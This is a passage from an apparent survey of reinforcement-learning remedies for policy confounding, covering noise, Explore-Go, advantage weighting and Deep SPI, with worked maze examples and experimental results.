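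The same treatment worked in Diversion but failed in Key2Door, probably because slips in the corridor rarely take the agent to the far end without the key. An agent that starts close to the key must slip several times in the same direction to get there without it. If the agent can only move left or right, half of the random actions are the best move anyway, so replacing 20% of its actions still leaves it making the best move 90% of the time. In Suau's later count, such an agent lacked the key in fewer than one in a thousand of its visits to the cell next to the door. In the T-Maze, by contrast, a slip or two can put the agent on the other path.

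Noise also has drawbacks. Random actions may be unacceptable where mistakes are dangerous, such as on a real robot. In a simulator, designers can instead use *domain randomization*, varying the environment at random during training. Sticky actions in Atari games are a mild example. But too much noise changes which policy is best. Suppose the shortest route runs for ten cells along a cliff, and the environment replaces 20% of the agent's actions with one of four random moves. The agent then has a 5% chance of stepping off the edge at each cell, and about a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of falling over the ten cells. It will learn to take a longer route away from the edge, even if there will be no noise after training.

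### Starting episodes away from the usual path

A more direct way to reach distant states is to begin episodes there. The method *Explore-Go* does this by walking the agent to a new place before its training episode begins. It first appeared in *Explore-Go* (2024). Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, developed it further in a paper whose earlier title was *Training on More Reachable Tasks*. Each episode has three stages:

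1. An exploration policy that ignores the task's rewards controls the agent for a random number of steps, up to a fixed maximum.
2. The main agent takes over and treats its current state as the start of the episode.
3. The main agent trains only on what happens after the handover.

The method changes only the starting states, so it also works with on-policy learning. It doesn't need a simulator that can restore an earlier state, unlike the resets to stored states that Lan and colleagues used for simulated bodies.

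Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small cross-shaped world. The agent must move from one of the four ends to the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different starting end and background colour. If the agent always goes straight to the centre, the colour predicts the right move as well as the agent's position does. A PPO agent learned all four levels but failed when the background was white. If the agent first wanders to other ends of the cross, each colour occurs with every position and stops predicting the move. Agents trained with Explore-Go did much better on the white background.

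This example is partly a case of policy confounding and partly of a misleading task. The starting states pair each colour with a position, but the pairing continues to hold only because the policy the agent settles on never visits the other ends.

The researchers also tested Explore-Go in *Four Rooms*, a grid in which the agent must pass through doorways to reach a goal. They trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 200 others with different doorways or goals. The method improved the test results of both DQN and PPO, although PPO did worse on the training levels. The exploration steps counted towards each agent's total, so extra experience doesn't explain the gain. Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze from the game platform ViZDoom, where the agent had to remember what it had seen.

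More varied data did not always help this much. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random transitions to DQN's replay buffer in Four Rooms, performance on new levels improved slightly, but value estimates became less accurate. Another method, which explored throughout training, covered more state-action pairs than Explore-Go but did worse on new levels and had larger value errors.

They attribute the errors to how DQN estimates values. To value an exploratory step, DQN uses its own estimate for the next state, which may be poor if the agent has seldom followed its current policy from there. With Explore-Go, the agent follows its policy from each new starting point and observes the results. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the benefit of wider data from that of more accurate values.

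The test levels were all *unreachable*, meaning that no behaviour in the training levels could have led to their states. The training and test levels came from the same distribution, but the results concern new levels, not new paths through familiar ones. Weltevrede and colleagues call the benefit of training on more states trivial for other paths through a training level, since the agent practises on the same states it will face, but this is the benefit that matters for policy confounding.

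Explore-Go would not work in the Frozen T-Maze. When the agent relies on memory, Explore-Go clears that memory at the end of the exploration phase, as if the episode had started there. An agent that took over halfway along the maze would not know the signal, because only the starting cell displays it. It could only guess the goal, and the episode would teach it nothing about using the signal. The method would need to pass the observations from the exploration phase to the agent.

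Explore-Go uses some steps that the main agent learns nothing from, and the PPO version trains a second agent to explore. *Explore-Go* reported mixed results on the Procgen games. Most of the successful tests involved reaching a particular place or position.

### Weighting samples by their advantage

Suau proposed a remedy that needs no new data. In policy gradient methods, such as PPO, each action in the training data changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

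$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \times \text{weight}.$$

The weight can be the action's Q-value or its advantage. Most current methods use the advantage because it makes the updates less erratic. Suau argues that using the advantage also reduces policy confounding.

The advantage compares an action with an average, and his argument depends on what that average includes. If the agent's representation is $\Phi$, the average covers all states that look alike under $\Phi$:

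$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s, a) = Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi}(\Phi(s)).$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, given only what $\Phi$ keeps of the state. The average then consists of this pair, with weight $p$, and all the other pairs that look alike, with weight $1 - p$. If $\tilde{Q}$ is the average Q-value of those other pairs,

$$V^{\pi}(\Phi(s)) = p \, Q^{\pi}(s, a) + (1 - p) \, \tilde{Q}.$$

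Substituting this into the definition gives Suau's theorem:

$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s, a) = (1 - p)\bigl(Q^{\pi}(s, a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr).$$

The more often a pair occurs, the smaller the first factor becomes. Common experiences therefore get less weight, and rare ones keep more.

Key2Door provides a check. Suppose the agent's representation contains only its location, and it chooses the best action half the time. In cell 6, next to the door, it has the key on 83.2% of its visits. The probability that it has the key and moves right is therefore $0.832 \times 0.5 = 0.416$. Moving right with the key has a Q-value of 1. The alternatives have Q-values of 0.662 for moving left with the key, 0.038 for moving left without it and 0 for moving right without it. Their weighted average is

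$$\tilde{Q} = \frac{0.416 \times 0.662 + 0.084 \times 0.038 + 0.084 \times 0}{0.584} \approx 0.477,$$

so the advantage is $0.584 \times (1 - 0.477) \approx 0.305$, which matches the published value.

The advantages change as the policy improves, but the two Q-values do not.

| Probability of the best action | Q-value of moving right with the key | Its advantage | Q-value of moving right without the key | Its advantage |
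|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | -0.695 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | -0.960 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | -0.994 |

An agent trained on Q-values gets the same strong push toward moving right every time it opens the door. If it is trained on advantages instead, this push almost disappears once success is routine, while the rare failure without the key has a large effect on training.

### Why the effect needs finite samples

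The theorem is a fact about averages and would hold for any set of numbers. It doesn't show that the agent will learn a different policy. In fact, subtracting a value that doesn't depend on the action leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. For any such value $b(s)$,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \, b(s) = b(s) \, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0,$$

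because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Suau notes that his result would therefore be irrelevant if agents followed the exact gradient. They don't, because they estimate it from a limited batch of samples.

The published Key2Door values show how large the difference can be. Suppose the agent is in cell 6 with the key and moves right with probability 0.9. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 and an advantage of 0.006, while moving left has a Q-value of 0.950 and an advantage of -0.044. If a single number sets the agent's preference for moving right, one sample changes that number in proportion to the following amounts.

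| Weight | After moving right | After moving left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ | $-0.9 \times 0.950 = -0.855$ | 0.0045 |
| Advantage | $0.1 \times 0.006 = 0.0006$ | $-0.9 \times (-0.044) = 0.0396$ | 0.0045 |

Q-value and advantage updates necessarily have the same expected total over ten visits, 0.045. But there is a 35% chance that the agent will move right on all of its next ten visits. In that case, the Q-value updates add 1.0 to its preference for moving right, about 22 times the expected total, while the advantage updates add only 0.006. If the network uses some of the same weights when the agent lacks the key, the excessive preference carries over to that situation. As the agent moves left less often, it also collects fewer of the samples that would correct the excess.

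### The advantage experiments

Suau trained agents on either Q-values or advantages in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, with ten runs in each condition. With PPO, agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and evaluation versions of the environments, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the evaluation versions. The results were similar with REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method. In swap tests, agents trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout the T-Maze and the row bit in Diversion, which also supported the account.

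PPO failed in the original experiments even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this failure to *advantage normalization*, a step in most PPO implementations that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard mean and spread. When he compared PPO with and without this step, the agents trained with it did badly in the Key2Door evaluation.

His explanation that normalization removes the scaling in his theorem is only partly true. Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so a rare failure still outweighs a routine success. But it stops the updates from shrinking overall as the policy settles. In a batch of only the cell 6 visits described above, normalization would raise the advantage of moving right from 0.006 to about 0.33. The result suggests that smaller updates late in training protect the agent, perhaps more than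 the reweighting of common and rare pairs does. Training on Q-values with a learning rate that falls as the policy settles could test this.

Normalization also enlarges the advantages, which makes the entropy bonus weaker in comparison, so the agent may act less randomly and produce fewer counterexamples.

Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the T-Maze. The improvement is expected if the problem comes from small samples. The T-Maze result also fits this explanation if the agent there had become so predictable that even a large batch contained no counterexamples.

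Training on advantages may have worked in the T-Maze because it prevented the correlation between location and signal from forming, rather than because it helped the agent resist it. Agents trained on Q-values settled on one path for each signal, but those trained on advantages kept using a variety of equally short routes. Their location therefore never became a reliable substitute for the signal, and they still needed the signal to choose a goal. Either effect would be useful, but helping the agent resist the correlation would matter more in tasks with only one good route.

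Key2Door has only one direct route, so variety among equally good routes can't explain the result there. But the advantage succeeded in a version where the agent could see whether it had the key, while noise failed in a harder version where the agent had to remember, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The theorem also assumes that the Q-values reflect the full state, as they do if the agent measures the rewards that actually follow. If the agent instead estimates them with a network that ignores the key, the Q-values are the same with and without the key, and the theorem no longer holds in this form. Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments and doesn't claim that using advantages guarantees a sound representation.

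### Updates that outrun the agent's representation

Policy confounding can also cause problems during training, when the agent uses what it learned under an old policy to choose a new one. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) addresses this with *safe policy improvement*, a family of methods that aim to ensure that a new policy is not much worse than the previous one. The agent learns a world model together with an encoder that turns each state into a simpler internal code.

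One way an update can go wrong is through an *out-of-trajectory world model*. The current policy seldom enters some region, so the model's errors there barely affect its average error. In one example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are negative, so a planner that relies on the model sends the agent there. The main cause is a lack of data, though the model may also have learned correlations that hold only under the old policy.

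The other case is a *confounding policy update*. Every action in state $s_1$ leads to $s_2$ with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and to $s_3$ with probability $\varepsilon$. In both of those states, the agent nearly always takes action $a_1$, which makes them about equally valuable, so the encoder gives them the same code. The reward for action $a_2$ is +2 in $s_2$ but $-2/\varepsilon$ in $s_3$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is -20. Suppose the agent tries $a_2$ once in every 1,000 visits to either state. In 10,000 trips, it will receive the reward of +2 about nine times and the penalty about once. In a shorter period it may well see only the reward. If it then switches to $a_2$ everywhere, its average reward is

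$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2.$$

In general, the average is $2(1 - \varepsilon) - 2 = -2\varepsilon$, which is always negative. The agent should use $a_2$ only in $s_2$, but it can't do this until the encoder distinguishes the two states, and almost nothing in the agent's old experience trained the encoder to do so.

Delgrange and colleagues present this problem as similar in spirit to policy confounding, but the two differ. In the T-Maze, the agent's policy determines which signal goes with which path, whereas here the environment determines how often the agent reaches $s_2$ and $s_3$. The old policy only hides that the difference between them matters. The damage also comes from the agent's own update rather than from an outside disturbance.

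### How Deep SPI limits an update

The proposed solution is to change the policy in small steps. For every state and action, the ratio of the new probability to the old one must satisfy

$$2 - C \leq \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} \leq C, \qquad 1 < C < 2.$$

With $C = 1.1$, an action can become at most 10% more likely in one update. An action the agent takes once in 1,000 visits therefore needs at least 66 updates to reach a probability of 50%. Well before then, the agent in the example will have received the penalty of -20 many times, and it can learn to distinguish the two states.

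Delgrange and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind steadily improve the policy in a finite environment, provided that the data cover every state and the agent knows the exact advantages. They also limit how far the new policy's return in the world model, $\rho(\bar{\pi}, \overline{\mathcal{M}})$, can differ from its return in the real environment, $\rho(\bar{\pi}, \mathcal{M})$:

$$\left| \rho(\bar{\pi}, \mathcal{M}) - \rho(\bar{\pi}, \overline{\mathcal{M}}) \right| \leq H \cdot \frac{L_R / \gamma + K L_P}{1/D - \gamma}.$$

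Here $H$ is the average length of an episode under the old policy, and $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the model's average errors for rewards and next states on the old policy's data. $K$ describes how sharply values can change between similar codes, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $D$ is the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. The theorem requires $C$, and therefore $D$, to be below $1/\gamma$.

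The bound shows that planning is safe when the model is accurate and the update is small, but it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $D = 1.005$ and episodes of ten steps, it allows the return to differ by about 2,000 times the reward error, so even an average error of 0.0005 would allow a difference of 1.

A further theorem shows that states with clearly different values will probably get different codes, but the probability depends on how often the old policy visits each state. States it almost never visits can share a code even when their values clearly differ, and those are the states that matter for out-of-trajectory generalization.

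The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on PPO, which already discourages large changes in action probabilities. DeepSPI subtracts the world model's prediction errors from each advantage before applying PPO's limit, so that learning the representation can't change the policy too much either.

### The Deep SPI tests

Delgrange and colleagues turned their second example into a small maze that the agent sees as an image. The agent is randomly sent to an upper corridor 80% of the time and to a lower one 20% of the time. At the end of either corridor, moving right gives a reward of 1. Moving up gives about 5.3 in the upper corridor but about −47 in the lower one.

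PPO gave the two end cells the same code and always moved right, for a discounted return of about 4.8. DeepSPI gave them different codes and moved up only in the upper corridor, for a return of about 8. Moving up in both corridors would have returned -1.1. PPO avoided this much worse policy but did not improve on its own mediocre one.

The maze doesn't test behaviour off the agent's usual path, because the agent visits both corridors throughout training. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the limit on updates, because DeepSPI not only had a tighter limit than PPO but also learned to predict rewards and next states, which may have been enough to separate the two cells.

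They also ran DeepSPI on Atari games, with eight runs per game. The games repeated the previous action with probability 0.3 and began with a period of idle actions. Across the standard set of 57 games, DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and DeepMDP, which learns a similar model without limiting its effect on the policy. DeepSPI's model also predicted next states better than DeepMDP's. A typical run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO.

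These scores don't measure out-of-trajectory generalization. The agents faced the same kinds of disturbance in training and in scoring, and no test moved a trained agent onto an unfamiliar path or changed a suspected proxy. A higher score could come from better features or more stable learning.

The published Atari settings also fall outside the theory, which requires $C$ to be below about 1.01 when the discount factor is 0.99. PPO's clipping limit was 0.1, which corresponds to $C = 1.1$. The maze experiment did use the tighter limit.

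A variant called DreamSPI addressed the problem of out-of-trajectory world models more directly, because it trained its policy on trajectories its world model generated. It made progress in several games, but its median score across games was below those of PPO and DeepMDP. Delgrange and colleagues say this was to be expected, because the model learned only from fresh data.

### What the remedies require

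The table compares the conditions for each remedy with the tests done so far. In an "off-path test", researchers put a trained agent on a path that it could take in training but seldom did.

| Remedy | What it requires | Off-path test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large replay buffer | Off-policy learning and enough room to keep early data | Three mazes | Better than a small buffer in all three |
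| Random actions | Slips that are safe and lead to the relevant states | Three mazes | Helped in two, failed in Key2Door |
| Explore-Go | Spare steps for exploration, and starting points from which the agent can learn without its earlier observations | None | Better on new levels of several tasks, mixed in Procgen |
| Advantages without normalization | Returns that reflect the full state | Three mazes, with the key visible | Better than Q-values in all three |
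| Deep SPI | Small updates and a model that is accurate on the agent's own data | None | Better than PPO in a toy maze and on Atari overall |

All the off-path tests in the table used mazes that Suau and colleagues designed to expose the problem. Lan and colleagues' trial of resets on simulated bodies remains the main test of a remedy on familiar tasks with more complex movement. Training drones on many tracks also helped, but the researchers tested those drones on new tracks.

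The remedies could also interfere with one another. For example, the Atari version of DeepSPI normalises its advantages, and normalising advantages was enough to make PPO fail in Key2Door. Running DeepSPI on the icy T-Maze with and without normalisation would show whether its world model compensates for this effect.
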